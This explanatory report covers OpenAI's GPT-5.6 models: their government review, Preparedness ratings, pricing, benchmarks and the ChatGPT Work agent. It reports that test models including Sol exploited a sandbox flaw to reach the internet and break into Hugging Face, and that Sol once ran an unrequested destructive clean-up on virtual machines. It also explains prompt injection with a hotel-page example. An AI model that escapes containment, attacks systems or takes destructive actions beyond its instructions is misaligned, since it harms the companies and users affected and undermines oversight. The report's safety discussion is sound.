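# OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the US Government Review Before Its Release

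## What is GPT-5.6, and why was its release delayed?

GPT-5.6 is a family of three large language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in the summer of 2026. Sol was OpenAI's flagship model at release, but the company has since built stronger ones. Terra costs less to use than Sol, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. All three write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out longer tasks on a computer.

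Selected partners had GPT-5.6 for about two weeks before the public did. OpenAI said in its 26 June announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that the US government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would have a stronger role, "approving access customer by customer," according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Information. OpenAI's public announcement mentioned only telling the government who the partners were, not waiting for it to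 approve each one.

The main dates in 2026 are these:

- 2 June: President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary arrangement for government access to the most capable models before their release.
- 26 June: OpenAI opened the limited preview of Sol, Terra and Luna.
- 9 July: OpenAI released all three to the public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first American model of its class to reach the public through a federal review.
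- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing, Sol among them, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How the models work

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. These models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token. OpenAI's launch post of 9 July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), listed Sol at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written.

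Before it answers, a GPT-5.6 model can produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning in which it tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons. More effort generally means more tokens, a longer wait and often a better result, so a single test score can mislead if the reader doesn't know which setting was used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore plots many results as curves across effort levels. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, although this one also includes findings by outside testers. The chain of thought also helps with supervising the model. OpenAI found that an automatic monitor that could read it was substantially better at detecting certain kinds of conduct than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

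A model becomes an agent when it acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. If a program crashes, a chatbot can suggest a fix, while an agent edits the files, runs the program again and keeps trying if it still crashes. Much of the concern about GPT-5.6 was about its use as an agent, because breaking into a computer system also takes many steps and failed attempts. Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them from affecting real systems. Sandboxes are software and can have flaws, and the July intrusion began when models being tested found one and used it to reach the internet.

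### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The worry that led to the June preview developed in April over a model from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale because of its skill at hacking.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to steal data or take control of a machine. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about and so have had no chance to fix. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash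 any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and combined them so that someone with an ordinary user's access could take over the whole machine. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering.

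At the time, outsiders could check only some of these claims. Anthropic could publish the details of the flaws described above because the makers of the affected software had already fixed them. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April. It had good reason to withhold the details, since an unfixed flaw is dangerous once it is public, but outsiders at first had to take the company's word for the total of "thousands".

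Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the model without releasing it. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic extended the offer to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected that other developers, some of them possibly less careful, would soon have models with the same abilities. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction on the day of the announcement, accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

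Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, the same day as the executive order, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. The order's framework concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models with especially advanced hacking skills. SiliconANGLE (2026) used Mythos Preview as its example when explaining the term.

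OpenAI announced Sol three and a half weeks later. It said Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as many tokens. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser component into a working attack. One benchmark is weak evidence that the two models are equally dangerous, but by OpenAI's own account, it was preparing to sell to anyone a model that rivalled, on this test, the one Anthropic had kept from the public. Stan reported that Sol's strengths in coding, biology and cybersecurity drew the federal scrutiny.

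### Why the same model helps attackers and defenders

Withholding such a model from everyone would also do harm, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Suppose a web server has a flaw that lets strangers read private files. The engineer who maintains the server has to find the flaw, show that it can be exploited, fix it, and then attack the fixed version to confirm that the fix works. An attacker needs only the first two steps and performs them in the same way, so either might use the same words to ask the model to demonstrate the flaw.

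OpenAI concluded from this that refusing too much is itself a security risk. If a model refuses everyone who asks about vulnerabilities, defenders lose a tool, while criminals can still use other models and their existing hacking software. A developer can respond by limiting who gets the model, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, or by selling it widely and screening how people use it. Classifiers, which automatically label content as safe or harmful, do much of the screening. The weak point of screening is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind because it works across many different requests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined the two approaches by screening use of the public version and offering verified security professionals a version with fewer restrictions.

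OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.6 in particular would favour defenders. Its tests suggested that the models were better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at carrying out a complete attack on a well-protected target. This would give defenders time to act, though OpenAI added that the opportunity might narrow as models improve. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that defenders use the time to fix the flaws they find and that users install the fixes. In the later intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, completed an attack on a real company. The intrusion is less direct evidence against Sol than it might seem, because it was driven mainly by a different model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an internal research model of comparable scale.

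### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It published the first version in December 2023. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applied to GPT-5.6. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and issued a separate document for new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

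The framework covers "severe harm" only, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Fraud against a single bank, however painful for the bank, would fall well below that line. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when there is a plausible and measurable path from it to severe harm, when the harm would not have been possible in that form without frontier AI, and when the damage would be immediate or beyond remedy. Three categories currently qualify:

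- Biological and chemical capability, where a model might make it easier to create weapons.
- Cybersecurity, where it might make attacks on computer systems more numerous or more powerful.
- AI self-improvement, where it might speed up AI research so much that people could no longer keep control of the results.

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a model is High if it helps someone with basic training make a known biological threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

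OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have suitable security controls while it develops the model. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company. For a model that is High in self-improvement, it requires only security controls. A Critical model must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI ever intends to release it. Because the company had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate, the 2025 rules require it to halt further development until it has.

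OpenAI came close to that situation a month after the release of GPT-5.6. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a later model, Astra. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest under closer monitoring. Because this was a partial pause for a model that might be Critical, it does not show how the company would apply the full halt.

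The rating is a matter of judgement. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for deeper study. It then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee oversees. OpenAI treats the test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out after release.

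An obvious objection to these rules is that OpenAI writes them, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. A government review offers an outside check, but these rules did not formally provide for the one GPT-5.6 went through.

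### GPT-5.6's rating and the delay

OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in biological and chemical capability and in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. None reached Critical. OpenAI had never before rated the smaller, faster members of a model family High in any category.

The flagship model's High cybersecurity rating cannot alone explain the delay. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 the same rating, and McNeal described the restricted start of GPT-5.6 as a departure from previous launches. The government's request does explain the delay, and it came when Mythos Preview had made officials and software companies far more alert to what such a model might do. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. It wrote that tests cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and it cited the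 size of the advance over earlier models. Some kind of staged release might therefore have happened without the government's request, but OpenAI gave no date on which it would otherwise have opened the models to everyone.

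## How do Sol, Terra and Luna differ?

The three models differ in size, price and speed. OpenAI introduced their naming scheme with GPT-5.6. The number gives the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are what OpenAI called "durable capability tiers", which it can update on separate schedules. GPT-6 Sol, for example, is a newer model in the same tier as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has disclosed little about the technical differences between the tiers. It sells them as three sizes, but the training section of its system card gives no architecture or parameter count (the number of adjustable values a model learns in training). The section describes the training of all three models together. Their data came from the public internet, outside partners, users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI filtered it for quality, personal information and harmful material, but did not list the datasets or say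 how much data it used. It then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to teach the models to reason. Buyers can't tell from this whether Luna is a compressed copy of Sol or a separately trained model, so they have to compare the tiers by price and performance.

### Prices and the cost of a task

These were the launch prices in US dollars per million tokens, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* listed them:

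| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |

Cached input is text that the model has processed recently. An agent typically rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step, so much of its input is repeated. OpenAI keeps the processed text for at least 30 minutes and charges 90% less to reread it. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Storing a passage and rereading it once therefore costs 1.35 times the input price, compared with twice the input price without the cache, so caching saves money from the first reuse.

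Suppose a model reads 200,000 uncached tokens and writes 20,000. Sol costs $1.00 for input and $0.60 for output, or $1.60 in total. The same job costs $0.80 with Terra and $0.32 with Luna. If 180,000 of the input tokens were cached, Sol's total would fall to $0.79.

This comparison assumes that all three models need the same number of tokens, but often they don't. A weaker agent may make a mistake, then use more tokens to read the error messages, reason about them and try again. If Terra needs more than twice as many input and output tokens as Sol, it costs more overall. Terra also cost half as much per token as GPT-5.5, so Sol and GPT-5.5 had the same price, and customers who switched from GPT-5.5 to Sol saved money only if Sol finished the work in fewer tokens.

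OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) says every generation since GPT-5 has aimed to complete longer tasks with fewer tokens. There is some evidence that GPT-5.6 achieves this. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Sol outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 85% fewer output tokens. At that ratio, Sol's output would cost less than Opus's even at five times the price per token. Lovable, which makes an app-building product, reported 35–48% fewer tool calls than with the previous model, though OpenAI chose that testimonial for its launch post. OpenAI estimated cost per task from simulations and warned that real costs may vary substantially.

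On 30 July, three weeks after launch, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and 20% for Terra, to $2 and $12. Sol's prices stayed the same. The example job now cost $0.64 with Terra and about $0.06 with Luna. Luna would have needed 25 times as many tokens as Sol to cost as much, so for most buyers the choice now depended on whether Luna could do the work at all. OpenAI suggested having Sol plan a change to a program and Luna write the code and run the tests.

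OpenAI attributed the price cuts to lower operating costs, which Sol had helped bring down. Under human direction, Sol had rewritten some of the low-level programs that run the models on AI chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Its experiments had also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. These gains alone cannot explain an 80% price cut. OpenAI also cited years of other improvements but gave no breakdown. It may also have accepted a smaller profit on Luna.

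Customers could pay double for Sol's new Fast mode, which ran up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI said the mode was just as intelligent.

### Max reasoning and ultra mode

GPT-5.6 introduced two new ways to use more computation on a hard problem. Max, the highest reasoning-effort setting, gives a model more time to explore alternatives and to check and revise its work. Ultra uses several agents, four by default. A lead agent divides up the task, subagents work on the parts in parallel, and the lead agent combines their results. For example, if the task is to compare the annual reports of eight companies, each agent might take two. The user waits less but pays for every agent's tokens. Ultra probably helps less when each step depends on the last, because such work is harder to divide.

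During the preview, only Sol had max and ultra. At launch, OpenAI made max available to everyone with access to GPT-5.6 in Codex, its coding agent, or in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer office tasks. Ultra required a Plus subscription or higher in Codex, and a Pro or Enterprise subscription in ChatGPT Work.

OpenAI compared ultra with a single Sol agent on several benchmarks. On BrowseComp, where an agent must find obscure facts on the web, ultra scored 92.2% and Sol 90.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, ultra scored 91.9% and Sol 88.8%. Sol was already near the top of the scale, so the gains in percentage points were small, but ultra failed about a fifth less often on BrowseComp and more than a quarter less often on Terminal-Bench. The text of OpenAI's launch post attributes the 92.2% BrowseComp score to "GPT‑5.6 Sol", but the post's results table lists it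 as ultra's.

OpenAI also tried 16 agents on BrowseComp and found that adding agents produced better results in less time. That finding doesn't address cost. For a customer on a budget, it matters more whether four agents beat one agent that uses the same total number of tokens.

### Coding and office work

OpenAI published results for dozens of benchmarks at launch. These are the main ones for coding and office work, with single-agent scores for Sol:

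| Benchmark | What it tests | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index v1.1 | Coding, terminal use and work in real codebases | 80.0 | 77.4 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complex command-line tasks | 88.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long engineering tasks in real codebases | 72.7% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks in 55 fields | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 46.9% |
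| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, as an Elo rating | 1,748 | 1,593 | 1,592 | 1,494 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 62.6% | 50.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |

For Agents' Last Exam, the text of the launch post gives Sol 53.6, nearly a point more than the table, without explaining the difference.

Luna scored within six points of Sol on the coding tests, at a fifth of Sol's launch price per token. The gap on Agents' Last Exam was even smaller, but Sol beat Luna by 17 points at operating a computer. Sol also had a clear lead on GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings to express how often one competitor should beat another. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's 155-point lead over Terra means that its work would win about 71% of direct comparisons with Terra's.

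The tiers differed even more on tests outside coding and office work. In MRCR, a model must reproduce the answer to one of eight similar requests hidden in a very long conversation. With conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Sol scored 91.5% and Terra 89.6%, but Luna only 41.3%. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, Sol scored 7.8%, Terra 0.8% and Luna 0.2%. Luna was therefore good value for well-defined programming work but a poor choice for questions about a very long document. Terra could handle such a document but had little of Sol's modest ability to cope with unfamiliar rules.

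Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's account. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, publishes both the Coding Agent Index and a broader Intelligence Index that covers agent work, coding and scientific reasoning. On the latter, Sol scored 58.9, Terra 55.0, GPT-5.5 54.8 and Luna 51.2. Results on both indices support OpenAI's claim that Terra roughly matched GPT-5.5 at half the price. Sol scored only about four points above GPT-5.5 on each index, a smaller advance than some of OpenAI's other results suggest. These are separate measurements, not repeats of OpenAI's tests, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests that OpenAI keeps internal. One of these is a set of management consulting tasks, on which OpenAI reported scores of 43.2% for Sol and 31.3% for GPT-5.5.

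### Medical questions

HealthBench Professional tests how well and how safely a model helps clinicians. Graders mark each answer against a list of criteria, so a long answer has more chances to earn points, even if a doctor would prefer a short one. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points on a 100-point scale. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. OpenAI worked out the size of the adjustment by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness.

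Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters, 1,228 over the mark, so it lost about 3.6 points and fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The adjustment affected the other models as follows:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| Terra | 3,618 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| Luna | 3,389 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |

The models rank in the same order with and without the adjustment, so the adjustment did not create the three tiers' lead over GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. Even Luna, the cheapest tier, beat GPT-5.5. The adjustment did widen the lead, in Sol's case from 6.9 points to 8.7. The launch post gives GPT-5.5 a score of only 49.5, which would make the lead larger still.

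The original HealthBench, a more general test, shows almost none of this progress. Sol and Terra both scored 57.0 on it, Luna 55.8 and GPT-5.5 56.5, while the original GPT-5 had scored 57.7. OpenAI thinks the older test is near the point where remaining differences are mostly noise, and says that gains on the professional version better predicted gains on its other internal health tests. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot examine the internal results it relies on. It is safer to conclude that GPT-5.6 improved at the kind of work clinicians give it.

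### The August versions

On 6 August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT. They replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had handled quick replies. Until then, subscribers had used Sol in chat only at medium effort or above. Plus and Pro subscribers received the updated Sol, with a slider whose settings, according to Android Authority, were Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Users on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, received Luna, with a button for harder questions. Unlimited text chats were to follow a week later.

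Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company had tuned the new Sol for everyday chat, with more direct answers and less formatting. From August, "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either of two models, depending on which product a person used.

OpenAI reported that, on difficult financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing a factual error were 68% less common with the new Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. On two other sets of questions, OpenAI found a reduction of roughly 60% for Sol and about 30% for Luna. An AI model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI had chosen questions likely to cause mistakes, so these percentages don't describe an average chat.

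The August Sol scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional and Luna 44.1, both below their July versions but well above GPT-5.5 Instant's 38.4. The drop does not necessarily mean the new models knew less medicine, since OpenAI was comparing them with models built for quick replies. Some of Sol's safety results were worse than those of the latest GPT-5.5 Instant. On prompts designed to be difficult, 76.5% of Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policy on gore, down from 82.7%, and 91.4% followed its policy on sexual content, down from 97.0%. OpenAI said a separate safeguard was meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. In simulated conversations about self-harm, also designed to be difficult, the share of replies that followed policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and that it would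 investigate the discrepancy.

The Decoder's article *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described the update as restricting free users to OpenAI's weakest model. Luna was the lowest of the three tiers, but it did better than the model it replaced on every version of HealthBench. Free users therefore got a better model, though the gap between them and paying users remained.

### Successors and retirement

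GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship for less than two months. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). GPT-6 Sol and another GPT-6 model followed on 22 September (Hall, *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with two more GPT-6 models*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra for advanced professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use (ケータイ Watch, *OpenAI、新AIモデル「GPT-6.2 Astra」と「GPT-6.2 Sol」を発表*, 2026). OpenAI had kept the name Sol, in line with its naming scheme, but no longer used it for its most capable model.

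A version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation reached ChatGPT's main chat tab on 24 November, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026, as Qué! reported in *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). The GPT-5.6 family was still available in early December. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some users complained the replacement was inferior.

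## What is ChatGPT Work, and how far can it be trusted to act?

ChatGPT Work is an agent inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it on 9 July 2026, the same day as GPT-5.6, which powered it. The user describes a finished result, such as a monthly budget report, and the agent gathers the information and produces the file, whereas the ordinary Chat mode answers questions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can make spreadsheets, slides, documents and small web apps, and can work on a project for hours. It can also run a job on a schedule, such as checking a set of websites each morning and sending a report.

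Work uses plugins to connect to programs such as Gmail, Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and customer databases. A plugin may also contain skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of job. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), an outsider's study of how the product is built, puts the number of available plugins at more than 1,000.

### Two versions of one agent

In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) described ChatGPT Work as two products under one name. The cloud version runs on OpenAI's servers and keeps running when the user's computer is off. It has a virtual machine, where it can write and run code, and a separate Chrome browser. It cannot open files on the user's computer, so the user has to upload them or keep them in a connected service. The local version runs in the desktop app, where it can use files on the computer and, with the user's permission,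 click and type in other programs.

Both versions are built on Codex. OpenAI had noticed that more than a million of Codex's five million weekly users were using it for work other than software development. It gave the same harness, the software that provides a model's tools and carries out its actions, a simpler interface. Codex still shows developers the changes to their code, while Work mostly shows the finished product. ChatGPT could already operate websites before July, an ability Shlok traced back to two earlier OpenAI products, Operator and ChatGPT agent. Work combined that ability with Codex's coding tools and subagents, and with a workspace that keeps its files between jobs.

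Work went first to the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans on the web and on phones, with Plus and Business to follow within days. OpenAI said the desktop version was available on every plan, including Free. Willison found at the end of August that neither version was open to anyone paying less than $20 a month, although OpenAI's product page later listed all plans for the desktop again. Work had no separate price. It drew on the same usage allowance as Codex, and longer jobs used more of it.

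### From request to finished document

*Get started with ChatGPT Work* (Stegall, 2026), a guide from OpenAI's training site, describes a user who wants a plan for the day but whose information is scattered across a calendar, an inbox and Slack.

1. The user connects Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. This is the first permission, because it settles what the agent can read and change.
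2. The user asks Work to find conflicts, deadlines and decisions, write a prioritised plan as a Google Doc with a link to the source of each item, and send a short summary on Slack.
3. Work searches the accounts and writes the document. The user can add instructions meanwhile, such as putting the top three priorities first. The guide has no approval step here.
4. Work asks for approval before it sends the Slack message. The user checks the text and the recipient.
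5. The user opens some of the links to check that the deadlines and priorities are right, and can then schedule the job for 7:30 every weekday morning.

Work asks for the user's approval before a step that would pass a mistake on to someone else. It doesn't require the user to check the document itself, so a misread deadline can go straight into the plan. Stegall tells users to review finished work before relying on it, a habit that gets harder to keep up with repeated use. Users who want to weigh in earlier can turn on what Zapier calls Plan mode, in which Work proposes a strategy and waits for approval before it starts.

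Users have more to check when they give Work less specific instructions. In OpenAI's webinar *Administering Work in ChatGPT*, a product manager showed a report on how an organisation used ChatGPT. She had not told Work where to find the data, so it chose the source it judged most accurate and produced the report, with graphs, in 16 minutes. Anyone relying on the report would have to check that choice as well as the arithmetic.

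### Permissions and approvals

The firmest limits on Work are those that do not depend on the model's judgement. The same product manager had asked Work to email a colleague, but the mail plugin had permission only to read, so the model could not have sent the message even if it had tried. When she told it to go ahead anyway, it replied that it could not.

OpenAI put a similar limit on the cloud browser. At launch, it could fill in forms on public pages but could not sign in to a website or make a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. About three weeks later, Shlok took over the browser and signed in to Google, and a later job was still signed in. In late August, OpenAI added a sign-in form. Voorhees (2026) tested it the next day in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The password goes directly to the browser and not to the model, a second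 model checks the page for signs of phishing, and cookies keep the user signed in. By default, Work needs the user's approval before it uses a website and separate confirmation for consequential actions. Users can also let it visit any site without asking, though OpenAI discourages this.

Asking the user for confirmation is a weaker safeguard than withholding a permission, because the model has to recognise that an action needs confirmation. Users can also delegate approval to another model, which inspects what the agent is about to do, in a mode that OpenAI's staff called "approve for me". This spares users a stream of requests that they might stop reading, but the second model may then be the only check on the agent's mistakes.

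Organisations can also choose whether to allow network access. Willison found that code running in Work's cloud machine could apparently reach any website by default, whereas Chat blocked such connections. OpenAI's staff said they kept their own network access on because the agent was much less useful without it. They suggested that companies turn it off if they wanted to be certain that an agent couldn't go online after seeing sensitive data.

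### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models for three kinds of mistake that matter in an agent like ChatGPT Work. It did not test Work itself, so the scores do not reflect plugin permissions, the reviewing model or any faults in the product. The scores remained relevant after the August update to Chat because Work kept the July models. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and appears to be the share of tests the model passed.

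| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: financial transactions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confirmation: high-stakes messages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Confirmation: general | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hidden instructions: connected apps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Hidden instructions: search and function results | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 | not given | 0.697 |
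| Avoiding overwriting | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.88 | not given |
| Avoiding overwriting and completing the task | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.44 | not given |

The confirmation tests measure whether a model operating a computer follows the policy on asking the user before risky steps. Sol's 0.98 for financial transactions means it got about 2 in 100 wrong. OpenAI did not publish the number of tests or describe the failures, so the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 may reflect only a few cases. If the same error rate held for real purchases and errors were independent, someone who made 50 purchases would have a 64% chance of at least one error.

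The hidden-instruction tests cover prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in material the model reads while working. Suppose Work is requesting quotes through several hotels' websites. One page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to paste the user's recent emails into the enquiry form. The model should treat it as page content, not as a command from the user, and carry on with the user's request.

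All three models resisted almost every attack delivered through connected apps such as email. OpenAI used stronger attacks for search results and function results (the output of software the model calls). Sol failed to resist 9% of these, compared with about 30% for GPT-5.4. There is no score for GPT-5.5, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came with GPT-5.6. Terra did better than Sol, even though Sol is the stronger and more expensive model. A 9% failure rate is too high to leave an agent unsupervised with both private data and unfamiliar websites, especially since OpenAI tested only known attacks and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. An attack that gets past the model may still fail if the agent lacks permission to send anything out.

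OpenAI tested whether its models would overwrite a user's changes and data when these were in the way of a task. Sol preserved them 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had previously relied on extra instructions telling its models to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them so that it could work more independently. This may explain part of the difference.

A model could get a perfect score for avoidance by doing nothing. The combined score therefore counts a test as a success only if the model also completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, so each completed the task and left the user's data alone in less than half of the tests. If the avoidance and combined scores cover the same tests, Sol completed the task in 53% of the cases where it left the user's data alone, and GPT-5.5 in 50%. The tasks were deliberately hard, so failure rates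 should be lower in everyday use. But inside OpenAI, Sol once ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that its user had not named. Anyone who gives Work an important folder would be wise to keep a copy elsewhere.

### What independent users found

Early reviewers liked what Work could do when it had access to the material. Barlow (2026), in *I tried using ChatGPT Work to run my life*, gave it household chores and reported that it handled them "like a pro". Willison asked it to find every place in London with a pelican in her piety, a medieval Christian image of a pelican feeding its young with its own blood, and to build a website about them. It published a site listing 28. He called the product very powerful but "extraordinarily confusing", partly because OpenAI's explanation of when to use Work described things he had done in Chat for years.

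The browser was less dependable. Voorhees couldn't get the new sign-in feature to work in Safari on his Mac. Some sites blocked him, and at other times the screen froze when he had to take over. On his iPhone he signed in to two sites, one of them after several rounds of CAPTCHAs, and Work then collected and analysed the data he wanted. Shlok found that Amazon's American site rejected the cloud browser and that Google Photos repeatedly timed out. Both jobs worked in the local version, so the remote browser was probably at fault, not the model. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) reported similar weaknesses in AI agents more generally.

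Shlok also found a fault that is easier to miss. When a user uploads a file, Work keeps one copy in that conversation and another in ChatGPT's file library, and changes to one copy don't carry over to the other. If a second conversation changes the library copy, the first keeps using the old version. A sales report could therefore be neatly formatted and correctly calculated but use last week's figures.

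The problems these reviewers ran into were mostly stalled jobs, which wasted their time but did no lasting damage. But a few people testing Work for some days are unlikely to find rare, serious errors, and some institutions set limits without waiting for evidence of them. California State University, Chico, barred Work from handling data the university classes as Level 1 or Level 2, and told users to review Work's actions carefully when it contacts outsiders or uses sites that need a login (Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*).

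### Work and Dots in December 2026

Work and Codex together reportedly had more than 10 million users within three weeks of Work's launch. By the autumn Work ran on GPT-6 models, so the scores above no longer applied to the models most of its users had. OpenAI had also added voice control, but users on the web and on phones still had to approve actions on screen (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said that Work and Chat would merge by the end of the year, but the cited version of the help page still described them as separate modes.

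A more consequential addition let an event, such as a new email in Gmail or a new message in a Slack channel, start a job. The user decides when a scheduled job runs, but a stranger can start an email-triggered job by writing to the user, and that message may be the first thing the agent reads. For these jobs, OpenAI kept the usual permissions and approval requirements, which matter more when nobody is watching the agent.

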